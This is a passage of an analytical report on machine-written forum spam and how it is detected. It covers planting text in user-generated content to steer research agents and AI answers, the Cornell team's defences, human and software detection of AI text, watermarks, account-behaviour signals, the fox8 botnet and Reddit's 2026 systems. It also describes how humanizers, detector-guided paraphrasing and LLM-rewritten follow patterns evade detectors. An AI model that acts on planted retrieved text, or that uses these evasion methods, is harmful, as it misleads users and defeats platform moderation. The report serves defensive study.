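New threads start without a search ranking, and most of OtterlyAI's didn't reach a useful one. Its busy subreddit ranked for 20 search phrases at an average position of about 50, which is around the fifth page of results. The quiet one ranked for seven, at an average of 72. The best result was fifth place for a phrase with about 210 searches a month. The test compared only two subreddits, with different posts in each, so it can't show that the fake engagement caused the difference.

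Most independent evidence is indirect. He, Ardi and colleagues studied how Bing ranks machine-written websites, and Visokay and colleagues compared AI text on well-linked and poorly linked pages. Neither study shows how planting a forum post affects search results.

Measuring this has also become harder. *User First Intelligence* (2026) relays trade-press reports that since September, Google has replaced some real results with social and forum sites when it suspects that rank-tracking software is searching. One tracker estimated that 8% of its pages were affected, and Ahrefs estimated 5–20%, depending on the provider. Rank-tracking data from autumn 2026 that seems to show forum spam ranking well may reflect these substitutions. OtterlyAI's test ended in June, before the reported changes.

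Spam that ranks poorly in search may still affect AI answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Google's AI summaries were missing from the first page of results for the same search. On average, the cited domains were more credible than the others on that first page. Their credibility is mildly reassuring about junk websites but not about planted comments, because all Reddit comments share the same domain.

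### The defences that the Cornell team tested

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to protect an agent. The simplest was to block eight sites that host user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This stops any attack that relies on those sites, but it also removes genuine advice and doesn't stop text planted elsewhere.

The researchers say that blocking makes reports worse, but the measured loss in quality is small. Co-STORM's average quality score, from a model that graded the reports, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the average number of sources retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The researchers argue that such scores mainly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible, particularly for questions such as where to eat, but their data doesn't establish it. On these numbers, blocking looks reasonable for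 topics where personal experience adds little.

They also compared finished reports to see whether a manipulated one would stand out. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, manipulated reports scored 0.86–0.89 against clean reports on the same question, while clean reports on different questions within a topic scored 0.72–0.80 against each other. This comparison was likely to favour the attacker, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than two on different questions. A better baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. Even so, adding one sentence to a report of about 550 words will barely change its overall meaning, so this kind of check seems unpromising. Checking whether each recommended company exists might work better, at least against invented ones, but the researchers didn't try it.

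The third defence was to screen the text before the agent used it. The researchers estimated that having an LLM judge the snippets would increase the number of model calls by 7–11% if it checked only UGC and by 33–61% if it checked everything. They did not estimate how many planted snippets an LLM would catch.

They did test three statistical methods that need little computation, on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. They reported the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, three planted and three genuine snippets make nine pairs, and a method that ranked six of them correctly would have an AUROC of 0.67.

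The three methods scored between 0.62 and 0.68. One of them measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Filters against planted text usually discard high-perplexity passages because some older attacks used garbled strings of words. Here the planted snippets had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, since real Reddit users write less smoothly than GPT-4o-mini. A filter set up in the usual way would do worse than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.33 to 0.39, and would mostly discard real people's posts. All three methods ran on versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, so newer detectors might do better.

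## Can the text itself give the spam away?

In experiments, ordinary readers are usually only a little better than guessing at recognising machine-written comments. If they could recognise them reliably, they could ignore or report them, and platforms would need less software.

### Can people tell?

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) used six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3, rewrite them using four different prompts. Each of the 214 participants, all regular LinkedIn users, saw one original post and three rewritten ones. They first rated how trustworthy and transparent the posts seemed, then judged whether a person had written each one without AI. They were right 49.1% of the time, wrong 37.7% and undecided for the rest.

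The paper calls this near chance, but participants judged the rewritten posts to be AI-written about twice as often as the originals (43% versus 22%). The task was hard because every post had started as a human draft and the models mostly changed its style and length.

Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't help. Participants recognised 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% when the prompt only said to refine the post. On average, rewriting didn't change how trustworthy the posts seemed. One prompt also asked the model to add an idea the author hadn't mentioned, and participants trusted those posts more than posts the models had only refined. A planted recommendation is a similar invention, so readers may not be suspicious of it either.

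Short posts written from scratch are also hard to recognise. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko recruited 250 people to sort tweets on political topics such as Brexit and abortion into human-written and machine-written. Accuracy was 61.2% for tweets that GPT-4o wrote from a simple prompt. It fell to 53.9% after the researchers fine-tuned the model by training it further on 2,000 real tweets. Fine-tuning each model in the study cost between 3 cents and $26, which a spammer could easily afford.

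*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell human posts from AI posts, separately from any habit of answering "human". It was 0.87 for text-only social media posts and 2.83 for posts with pictures. A reader without that habit who judged equal numbers of human and AI posts would be correct about 67% and 92% of the time, respectively. If undecided answers are left out, the LinkedIn participants' sensitivity is about 0.7, close to the text-only figure.

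Accuracy varies with the task. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes accuracy estimates of 54% and 78%, and one of 85% for people judging whether a conversation partner might be a chatbot. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), an early study of social media threads, 1,095 participants identified only 42% of posts correctly.

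Experience with LLMs seems to make people much better at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, half of them written by LLMs. Four people who didn't use LLMs for writing recognised 57% of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. Five people who often wrote or edited with LLMs recognised 93% and wrongly flagged 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, some of which had been paraphrased.

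A forum moderator who uses LLMs every day might therefore be much better than the average reader at recognising machine-written text. But the experts relied on clues such as overused words ("crucial", "vibrant"), formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, and a two-sentence comment about a face spray has little room for any of these. Individual experts were also less reliable than the group, and one recognised none of the 30 articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written with instructions to seem human. At $2 per reader, a panel of five costs $10 per article, compared with ten cents per placement in the earlier worked example.

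### How text detectors work

An LLM writes by choosing words that it considers likely, so a second LLM tends to find the result predictable. Perplexity measures this. A scoring model reads the text and works out what probability it would have given to each token that actually came next. For T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Low perplexity, which means that a language model can predict the text easily, suggests a machine author. If the model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

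Log-rank uses each token's place in the scoring model's list of candidates instead of its probability. If four tokens rank 1st, 1st, 2nd and 8th, the average natural logarithm of their ranks is 0.69. Machine text usually has a lower average than human text, because LLMs pick from near the top of the list. The logarithm makes the difference between 1st and 8th place count for much more than the difference between 1,001st and 1,008th.

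Neither measure works well by itself any more. *DetectZoo* (2026), which describes a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports that on one set of news articles, log-likelihood (another form of perplexity) had an average AUROC of 0.48 and log-rank had 0.46, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

One problem is that perplexity depends on the subject as well as the author. A machine-written comment about an obscure peptide may contain more surprising words than a person's comment about the weather. Binoculars, the free detector that He and colleagues used to count machine-written websites, tries to correct for this. It uses two closely related models and compares how surprising the text is with how surprising a machine's text would be at the same points:

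B = [−Σₜ log qₜ(xₜ)] / [−Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)]

Here xₜ is the token at position t, qₜ is the first model's set of probabilities for that position, pₜ is the second model's, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The top line is the actual surprise, and the bottom line is the surprise expected if the second model had chosen the tokens. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

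Suppose the machine-written peptide comment has an average surprise of 3.2 per token where 4.0 was expected, so B is 0.80. The human comment about the weather has 2.4 where 2.5 was expected, so B is 0.96. With a published cut-off of about 0.85, Binoculars would flag only the peptide comment. Perplexity alone would make the weather comment look more machine-like. Fast-DetectGPT works similarly but subtracts the expected value instead of dividing by it, then scales the result by how much the value normally varies.

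Such methods can mistake famous text for machine-written text because the scoring models have memorised it. He and colleagues found that their system classified a website hosting the Bible as mostly machine-written.

Trained classifiers instead use a neural network that developers train to separate texts known to be written by people from texts known to be written by machines. To reduce false positives, Pangram Labs looks for human texts that its classifier wrongly flags as machine-written, has an LLM write a matching text for each, and trains the classifier again on both (Emi and Spero, 2024). This forces the network to learn what distinguishes the two versions rather than what they have in common, such as the topic.

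Another option is to ask an LLM whether a human or a machine wrote a text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested 15 models this way. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct labeled most machine-written text as human, while GPT-4o caught more of it but also wrongly flagged many human texts. Most of the newest models had low rates of both errors.

### Accuracy on short posts

Every text detector has less evidence when the text is short. He et al. cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts of 256 tokens but 20% of those of 128 tokens, which is roughly 100 words, and many comments are shorter than that.

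*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an independent audit by two University of Chicago economists, reports the best results for short text. The audit tested 160 human texts of under 50 words, many of them product reviews, and the same number from each of four LLMs. Pangram, a commercial detector, missed very few of the machine-written texts in most categories and wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed considerably more. These results are encouraging because spammers plant text much like short product reviews. But the audit used mid-2025 models with a straightforward prompt, and 160 texts are too few to measure a small false positive rate precisely.

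Detectors did far worse when researchers fine-tuned the model that wrote the posts. Dawkins and colleagues found that GPTZero classified 94.5% of tweets correctly when half came from ordinary GPT-4o and half from people. With the fine-tuned version, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49.4%. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's own tweets reached 71.6%, but a platform could train one only if it had the spammer's private model. Training on tweets from similar fine-tuned models worked less well.

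In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) got even worse results with posts about disasters. They reduced 3,000 real posts to basic facts, such as the place and the number of deaths, and had a fine-tuned open model write a new post from each set of facts. They then tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and LLM judges, using models from five families. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. With cut-offs meant to limit false positives to 5%, the best configuration caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts and flagged 5.5% of the human ones, which is worse than flagging posts at random.

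No method could tell some of the model's posts from the human ones, because in 7% of cases the model's post was identical to a lightly proofread version of the human one. There are a limited number of ways to write that an earthquake killed 82 people in the Philippines, or that "I switched to this brand and my skin cleared up".

*CrisisFake* also shows how a trained classifier can appear better than it is. Retraining part of a social media detector on disaster posts raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82. But a simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links and length, did better than a retrained detector at separating original human posts from the model's factual ones (0.78 against 0.73). When the researchers removed most of those features, the retrained detector's score fell to 0.59, because it had partly learned differences that came from how they made the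 dataset.

Neither study of fine-tuned models tested Pangram, and the Chicago audit didn't test fine-tuned models. None of the three therefore covered the hardest realistic case, in which the best commercial detector has to identify short comments written by a spammer's own fine-tuned model.

### New models and rewritten text

Commercial detectors do well on longer text from recent models unless the writer tries to evade them. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words, written either by 99 published authors before ChatGPT's release or by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model imitated an author after seeing five samples of their writing, then wrote on the same topic from a basic prompt.

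| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Missed, basic prompt | Missed, imitating an author | Missed, imitating a blogger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 6% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 19% |

Free detectors have not kept up with the newest models, as He and colleagues found with Binoculars, so volunteer moderators who rely on them have much weaker protection than these figures suggest.

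Spammers can also run their text through a paraphraser or a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites machine text to evade detectors. In Russell and colleagues' tests, Binoculars at its standard setting caught all 30 of GPT-4o's unparaphrased articles but only 18 of 30 paraphrased ones. Of the 30 articles that o1-pro wrote to seem human, Binoculars caught 2, GPTZero 14 and Pangram 27.

Pangram's resistance to humanizers may not have lasted. In August 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all long passages after a tool called StealthGPT had rewritten them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested a different tool, Undetectable AI, and found that Pangram's average score for rewritten texts fell to 0.03–0.04, close to a confident verdict of "human". Pangram and GPTZero also agreed much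 less about which texts looked suspicious, with the rank correlation between their scores falling from 0.74 before rewriting to 0.19 afterwards. The two studies used different texts and tools, so they don't prove that Pangram got worse, but a detector's success against one humanizer is clearly weak evidence that it will withstand another.

*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) notes that plain paraphrasing evades many detectors but can make text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag. Paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores works even against robust detectors. Spammers have little reason to do this on a platform that doesn't check text. If platforms began removing posts based on detector scores, more spammers would probably adopt these methods, and the detection rates in studies of unaltered text would be too optimistic.

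### When most comments are genuine

Even an accurate detector can produce many wrong flags if spam is rare. Suppose a forum gets 1,000,000 comments, of which 20,000 (2%) are machine-written spam and people wrote the rest. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate correctly flags 16,000 comments and wrongly flags 9,800, so people wrote nearly four in ten flagged comments.

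Wrong flags also build up for active members. With a 1% false positive rate, a member who posts 20 comments has an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag. Requiring three flags before acting would cut that chance to about 0.1% if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a person's style once is likely to do so again.

The table repeats the calculation with measured error rates. The second and third rows keep the 80% detection rate, so only the false positive rate changes.

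| Source of the error rates | Detection rate | False positive rate | Spam flagged | Genuine comments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 80% | 1% | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% |
| Pangram on Amazon reviews under 50 words (Jabarian and Imas) | 80% | 1.9% | 16,000 | 18,300 | 47% |
| Pangram 4 on web pages from before 2022 (Visokay and colleagues) | 80% | 0.01% | 16,000 | 100 | 99% |
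| Social media detector on disaster posts (Zhou and Zhan) | 10.4% | 6.7% | 2,100 | 65,700 | 3% |

Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 pages archived before 2022, and it flagged only two. False positives would hardly matter at that rate, but the result may not hold for comments, because every page had at least 500 characters of main text and the same company's software made far more mistakes on very short reviews.

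Most tests are too small to establish such a low rate. When a detector makes no mistakes on n human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, that is 0.6%, which would mean about 5,900 wrong flags on this forum. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no errors on 200 human texts, but the true rate could still be up to 1.5%.

A forum can reduce wrong flags by raising the cut-off score, but it will then miss more spam. It also has to decide how to treat the "mixed" verdicts that Pangram and GPTZero return for text that seems partly human. Epoch AI found that counting these as detections would have cut Pangram's misses on imitated writing from 10% to 6%. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting them raised false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT. For GPTZero, the rate rose about tenfold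 when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts.

### Who gets wrongly flagged?

Detectors based on perplexity are most likely to wrongly flag people who write predictable prose. Somebody writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and safer sentence structures, which are easy for a scoring model to predict. Dawkins and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and others that made this problem widely known. In it, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written for an English-language test, but very few essays by American schoolchildren.

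That figure is too old to apply to current detectors, and later work shows that the bias isn't inevitable. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues at the testing company ETS trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found no bias against non-native speakers. But their training data included many essays by the kind of people they were testing. A commercial detector may have been trained on text by people much less like a forum's members.

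Bias in false positives remains a concern. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a 2024 paper's claim that they fall disproportionately on non-native speakers and on scholars with distinctive writing styles. Recent audits by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas don't settle the matter, because they report false positives by genre rather than by the writer's first language.

A detector can have a low overall rate of wrong flags but a high rate for a small group. If second-language writers posted 5% of the comments, and a detector wrongly flagged 10% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be about 1%, but about half of the wrong flags would be on comments by second-language writers.

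Factors other than language also matter. The study of autistic Reddit users found a much smaller gap, of 0.4 percentage points. Originality.ai flagged 10% of Epoch AI's fiction passages, all by published authors. Visokay and colleagues set the cut-off of Pangram's free model so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a standard test set. But on real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only ones and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. These errors tended to cluster on particular websites, so page templates, rather than writing style, may have caused many of them.

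### Watermarks

A watermark avoids much of this guesswork because the model's operator deliberately puts a signal in the text. In the best-known design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software randomly divides the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens before the model chooses each token, then makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. The preceding token and a secret key determine each split. Readers don't notice the signal, but anyone with the key can reconstruct each split and count the favoured tokens in the text.

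Unmarked text should contain favoured tokens only as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far the count is above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is how many of them come from the favoured lists, and γ is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the excess of favoured tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the typical size of random variation.

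Suppose γ is 0.5 and the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens to 72%. A 25-token comment then has 18 favoured tokens instead of the expected 12.5, which gives a z of 2.2. A 200-token comment has 144 instead of 100, which gives a z of 6.2. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score 6.2 or more by chance, but about 2% of unmarked 25-token comments would score at least 2.2. On a forum with 980,000 unmarked comments of that length, a threshold of 2.2 would wrongly flag about 21,000 of them.

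A stricter cut-off of z = 4 gives only about three false positives per 100,000 texts of a few hundred tokens. A text with 72% favoured tokens needs to be about 83 tokens long, or around 60 words, to reach that cut-off. A 25-token comment would need 23 favoured tokens, and only about 1.5% of watermarked comments that short would have that many by chance. Short comments are therefore hard to mark reliably, however good the software is. A stronger watermark would help, but it would also push the model towards worse word choices.

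Text with few possible wordings is also hard to mark. If the model has to give a product's name, price and ingredients, the software can't swap them for favoured alternatives. If favoured tokens made up 60% of a text instead of 72%, it would need 400 tokens to reach z = 4.

For long text, a watermark has an advantage over the other methods because its false positive rate follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on whose writing a company used for training. People's writing should match the secret lists about half the time, whether or not they are native speakers or novelists.

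The largest deployment of a text watermark is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024 and uses in Gemini. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's normal predictions and runs a knockout tournament between them, rather than raising the probability of a favoured list. A secret key gives each candidate a random-looking score in every round, and the candidate with the higher score wins. Marked text therefore has unusually high scores on average, which a detector with the key can measure. In a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. The detector still needs enough text, and Google says in its documentation that the system works less well on factual answers and on text that someone has thoroughly rewritten or translated.

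Rewriting quickly weakens a watermark. In the favoured-list design, a token still counts as evidence only if both it and the token before it are unchanged. If a paraphraser that adds no watermark replaces half of the tokens at random, only a quarter of the adjacent pairs remain intact. In the 200-token example, the favoured share falls from 72% to about 55.5%, and z falls from 6.2 to 1.6.

A spammer can also avoid watermarks by choosing a model without one, as Radivojevic and colleagues point out. Zhou and Zhan note that watermarks require the cooperation of model or platform providers. Anybody can download an open-weight model, and a spammer who does so runs the software that picks each token and can leave the watermark out, whatever the law requires of the company that released the model. Watermarks are therefore most likely to catch spammers who paste unchanged answers from a major company's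 assistant, and to identify honest users who do the same.

### Honest people write with AI too

In the forum example, people wrote all 980,000 genuine comments without help. On a real forum, some members would use an LLM to translate a comment or tidy it up, and a detector might flag those comments too.

How often text written with an LLM's help gets flagged depends partly on the detector. Visokay and colleagues tested two free detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with LLMs. Pangram's free model flagged 94% of the texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%. A system by He and colleagues, which uses Binoculars, misclassified fewer than 1% of websites whose human-written text an LLM had polished. A platform that wants to avoid flagging such users might therefore prefer a detector that scores worse on an ordinary accuracy test.

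Joos and colleagues divide AI use into four stages, which are brainstorming, restyling a human draft, adding new content to it, and generating a whole post from a brief instruction. None of these stages corresponds to spam. A marketer could write a dishonest recommendation and use an LLM only to fix the spelling, while a genuine customer could give an LLM a few words about a mattress and post what it writes.

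Honest authors also have reasons to keep using AI. Wu and colleagues found that a LinkedIn author's posts received about 1.5% more reactions and comments for each 0.1 increase in the detector's 0-to-1 score. The posts' greater length, fewer links and other features account for most of this correlation, but it gives no sign that readers penalise people for AI-assisted writing.

Suppose that honest members used an LLM to write 50,000 of the forum's genuine comments, or 5%. The detector from the worked example would now flag 16,000 spam comments, 40,000 honest AI-assisted ones and 9,300 written entirely by people. About 86% of the flagged comments would be machine-written, but only about a quarter would be spam. Even a perfect detector would flag 50,000 comments from honest members along with 20,000 spam comments, and it would miss every advertisement that a paid poster had typed by hand.

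## Can platforms and moderators catch it by behaviour?

Platforms can look at what accounts do instead of how their posts read. Getting an account, posting and collecting votes all leave traces, whether a person or a machine writes the text. Checking these traces can catch a paid poster who types every word by hand, and it gives a platform no reason to suspect a member who only uses ChatGPT to fix their grammar. But it can lead to different mistakes, such as flagging honest people who join a forum, post nothing for a year and recommend a popular mattress.

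### The signals

| Signal | What it suggests | How an honest account can show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very fast posting | A program is posting, or somebody is pasting prepared text | A member drafts several replies offline and posts them together |
| New account | Somebody registered it to advertise | Every member was new once |
| Long silence, then a burst of posts | The account has changed hands | A member loses interest for a few years and comes back |
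| Shared titles or text | The accounts work from the same brief | Members copy the same headline or press release |
| Synchronised posts | One person or program schedules them | A product launch or a sale |
| Votes from the same group of accounts | Somebody is buying or trading votes | Friends read the same threads |

Posting speed is the easiest signal to understand. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs seven and a half minutes to write a 300-word comment, so an account that posts one every 20 seconds can't be run by a person typing each comment. But speed only reveals automation, and many automated accounts are harmless, such as those that post football scores. Since April 2026, Reddit has put an "App" label on accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to PPC Land (2026). A spammer can also evade a speed check by making the program wait between posts.

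Votes are harder to fake convincingly, because the same accounts tend to vote repeatedly for one client's comments. However, only the platform can see who cast them, so neither volunteer moderators nor outside researchers can use this signal on Reddit.

Platforms rarely publish the signals they use, but Reddit once revealed some by accident. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (2026), by lyra, a former moderator, reproduces notes from the company's spam filter that a third-party app displayed in 2021. One note, apparently with the names changed, concerns a comment from an account that was 0.06 days (about an hour and a half) old and had a karma of −1. The note lists four reports, the internet provider, email provider, browser and language settings, and a code that seems to describe how the browser set up its encrypted connection.

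Only one item in the note, a spam score of 0.73, seems to come from the comment's wording. The technical details could link a new account to a banned one even if their posts had nothing in common. Reddit has changed its defences since 2021, so the note is better evidence of what data a platform holds than of how Reddit's filter works now.

### Comparing two accounts

Many coordinated accounts look ordinary individually, so researchers calculate how similar each pair of accounts is and then group the similar ones. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) lists the data usually used for this, which are when accounts post, the posts they repeat and the links they share.

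The calculation works the same way for product mentions. Suppose that a forum counts how often three accounts have recommended each of four products:

| Account | Mattress | Face spray | VPN | Coffee grinder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Each row is a vector, which here just means an ordered list of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

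similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For counts like these, the fraction lies between 0 (no products in common) and 1 (the same products in the same proportions).

For A and B, the top of the fraction is 4×5 + 3×2 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 26. The lengths are √26 and √30, or about 5.10 and 5.48, so the similarity is 26/27.9, or 0.93. For A and C, the top is 9 and the lengths are 5.10 and 6.08, so the similarity is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.8, the forum would link A to B but not to C.

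The measure ignores how much an account posts, so it can be misleading for members who rarely post. Two strangers who have each recommended the same popular mattress once, and nothing else, have a similarity of exactly 1. A forum can require a minimum number of posts before it compares accounts, but this also exempts a spammer who uses each account only once or twice.

Popular products cause a similar problem. Suppose two members have each mentioned a famous mattress four times and a different obscure product once. Their similarity is 16/17, or 0.94, slightly higher than that of A and B. A common remedy gives rare items more weight by multiplying each count by ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts on the forum and n is the number that have mentioned the item. If 2,000 of 10,000 accounts have mentioned the mattress, its weight is 1.6. If only 10 have mentioned each obscure product, each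 has a weight of 6.9. The members' similarity then falls to 0.46, well below the threshold.

Even a strict threshold produces false matches on a large forum, because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs. If one in 100,000 innocent pairs crosses the threshold, the forum gets about 500 false links, involving up to 1,000 accounts. It is safer to look for groups of linked accounts or to require a second signal.

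Timing can serve as that second signal. If two accounts each mention the same face spray on 10 days out of 100, and choose their days independently, they will share one day on average. The chance that they share seven or more is less than one in a million. But real people do not choose their days independently, because a discount or a popular video can send many of them to the forum at once.

An agency that knows about these checks can give each account a different mix of clients and scatter the posts over random days. This takes more accounts and planning, and it can't remove the signal completely, because a client who pays for twenty mentions of a spray needs twenty posts that name it. Tang and colleagues relied on this to trace the Chinese network through its clients' names.

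### The fox8 botnet

In 2023, Yang and Menczer reported an early example of a Twitter network that apparently used ChatGPT to write its posts. They found it because its operator carelessly let the accounts tweet stock replies in which ChatGPT refused a request and identified itself as an AI language model.

The researchers searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of these accounts were probably not bots, since the researchers judged that 76 in a sample of 100 belonged to people posting or sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, registered on 8 and 9 February 2023. The researchers collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the network fox8, after one of the sites.

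The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and the websites urged visitors to install suspicious software. The operation combined covert promotion, automated accounts and machine-written text, which studies usually measure separately. It is less clear whether the operator wanted to influence search engines, because the tweets seem to have been meant for people who would click the links.

The accounts lacked several common warning signs. Most were more than seven years old, so a rule against new accounts would not have caught them. They had 74 followers on average, and many posted selfies copied from other people's accounts. Viewed individually, each account had a natural-looking mix of original tweets, replies and retweets.

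As a group, the fox8 accounts looked much less natural. Each had about 14 followers from within the network, and follower counts varied much less than they do among real people. Pairs of fox8 accounts were about twelve times as likely to have replied to each other as pairs in a comparison group of accounts that had also posted the giveaway phrase (0.2% against 0.016%).

Botometer, a well-known tool that scores Twitter accounts one at a time from 0 to 5, missed almost all of them at a cut-off of 2.5. It bases each score on more than 1,000 features of the account's profile, posts and connections. Its developers trained it before ChatGPT existed.

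Text detectors did little better in practice. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. OpenAI's own detector, averaged over each account's tweets, looked promising on a test set of 1,140 bots and 1,140 people. Its best F1 score was 0.84. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

The researchers then applied the same cut-off to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it labelled 815 (41%) as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. For example, "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60, when the cut-off was 52.7.

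According to the paper's abstract, coordination patterns can reveal the network. This is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. Yang and Menczer describe the shared links, hashtags and replies, but they did not measure how many of the accounts a coordination detector would catch. Testing a detector on the shared links would also be circular, because the researchers had used those links to select the accounts. They expected a detector built on these patterns to struggle with other botnets.

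Searching for refusal messages is unlikely to reveal a modern network, because its operator can remove them with a simple keyword filter or choose a model that doesn't refuse. Twitter also ended free data access for researchers in 2023, which has made this kind of outside search much harder.

### Language models on both sides

LLMs can also help with detection. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models an account's profile details, its posts and a description of its followers and the accounts it followed. Five versions of the detector each received a different selection or arrangement of this information, and their majority vote determined whether the account was classified as a bot. The researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on only 1,000 labelled accounts from each of two Twitter datasets, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22.

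| What the fine-tuned detector saw | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on TwiBot-22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts only | 76.7% | 72.7% |
| Profile details only | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| Profile details, posts and connections | 89.0% | 71.8% |
| Majority vote of all five versions | 89.9% | 76.9% |

On TwiBot-20, information about the account and its connections helped detect bots much more than the text did. On TwiBot-22, versions of the detector that used only one type of information performed about equally well, so the TwiBot-20 result may partly reflect how that older dataset was compiled. The claimed improvement of "up to 9.1%" over earlier detectors is the relative increase in F1 on TwiBot-22, from 0.726 to 0.792. In accuracy, the best earlier detector on TwiBot-22 was only 1.4 points behind.

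The same models also helped bots evade detection. Feng and colleagues had LLMs rewrite the bots' posts. In some versions, the LLM revised a post repeatedly, using a classifier's score to make it seem more human. They also had the models choose which accounts a bot should follow or unfollow. The rewritten posts generally kept the original content, so the bots could still have served their purpose.

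The worst-hit detector, BotRGCN, relies partly on connections between accounts. Its F1 fell 29.6%, from 0.766 to 0.539, when an LLM changed only whom the bots followed. Removing a suspicious connection generally helped bots evade detection more than adding an innocuous one. The fine-tuned ensemble held up much better, and its accuracy never fell below 85%.

These results come from old data and old models, and the researchers were looking for bots, so a paid human poster would have counted as a genuine user. The experiment also did not alter an account's age or follower count, on the grounds that an LLM can't easily change them. But a spammer can buy an old account with many followers.

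### Reddit's system in 2026

Reddit now uses LLMs on a much larger scale. It announced on 6 July 2026 that its improved systems had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The company checks signals when someone creates an account, to stop suspicious users before they can post. It also uses LLMs to find coordinated behaviour and "artificial hype" that its older systems missed. LLMs have an advantage here because they can recognise the same sales pitch in two comments that share hardly any words.

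Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had also reported in June that the company blocks up to 23 million spam views a day and revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes, according to PPC Land. Revoking votes could protect AI answers as well as threads, since Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit's own AI search mostly selects comments with high scores.

Reddit must have estimated how many people would have seen each post, because the blocked views never happened. Dividing the maximum of 23 million blocked views by 25,000 posts gives 920 views per post, though the two figures may not cover the same posts or period. Many planted comments would never have reached 920 people.

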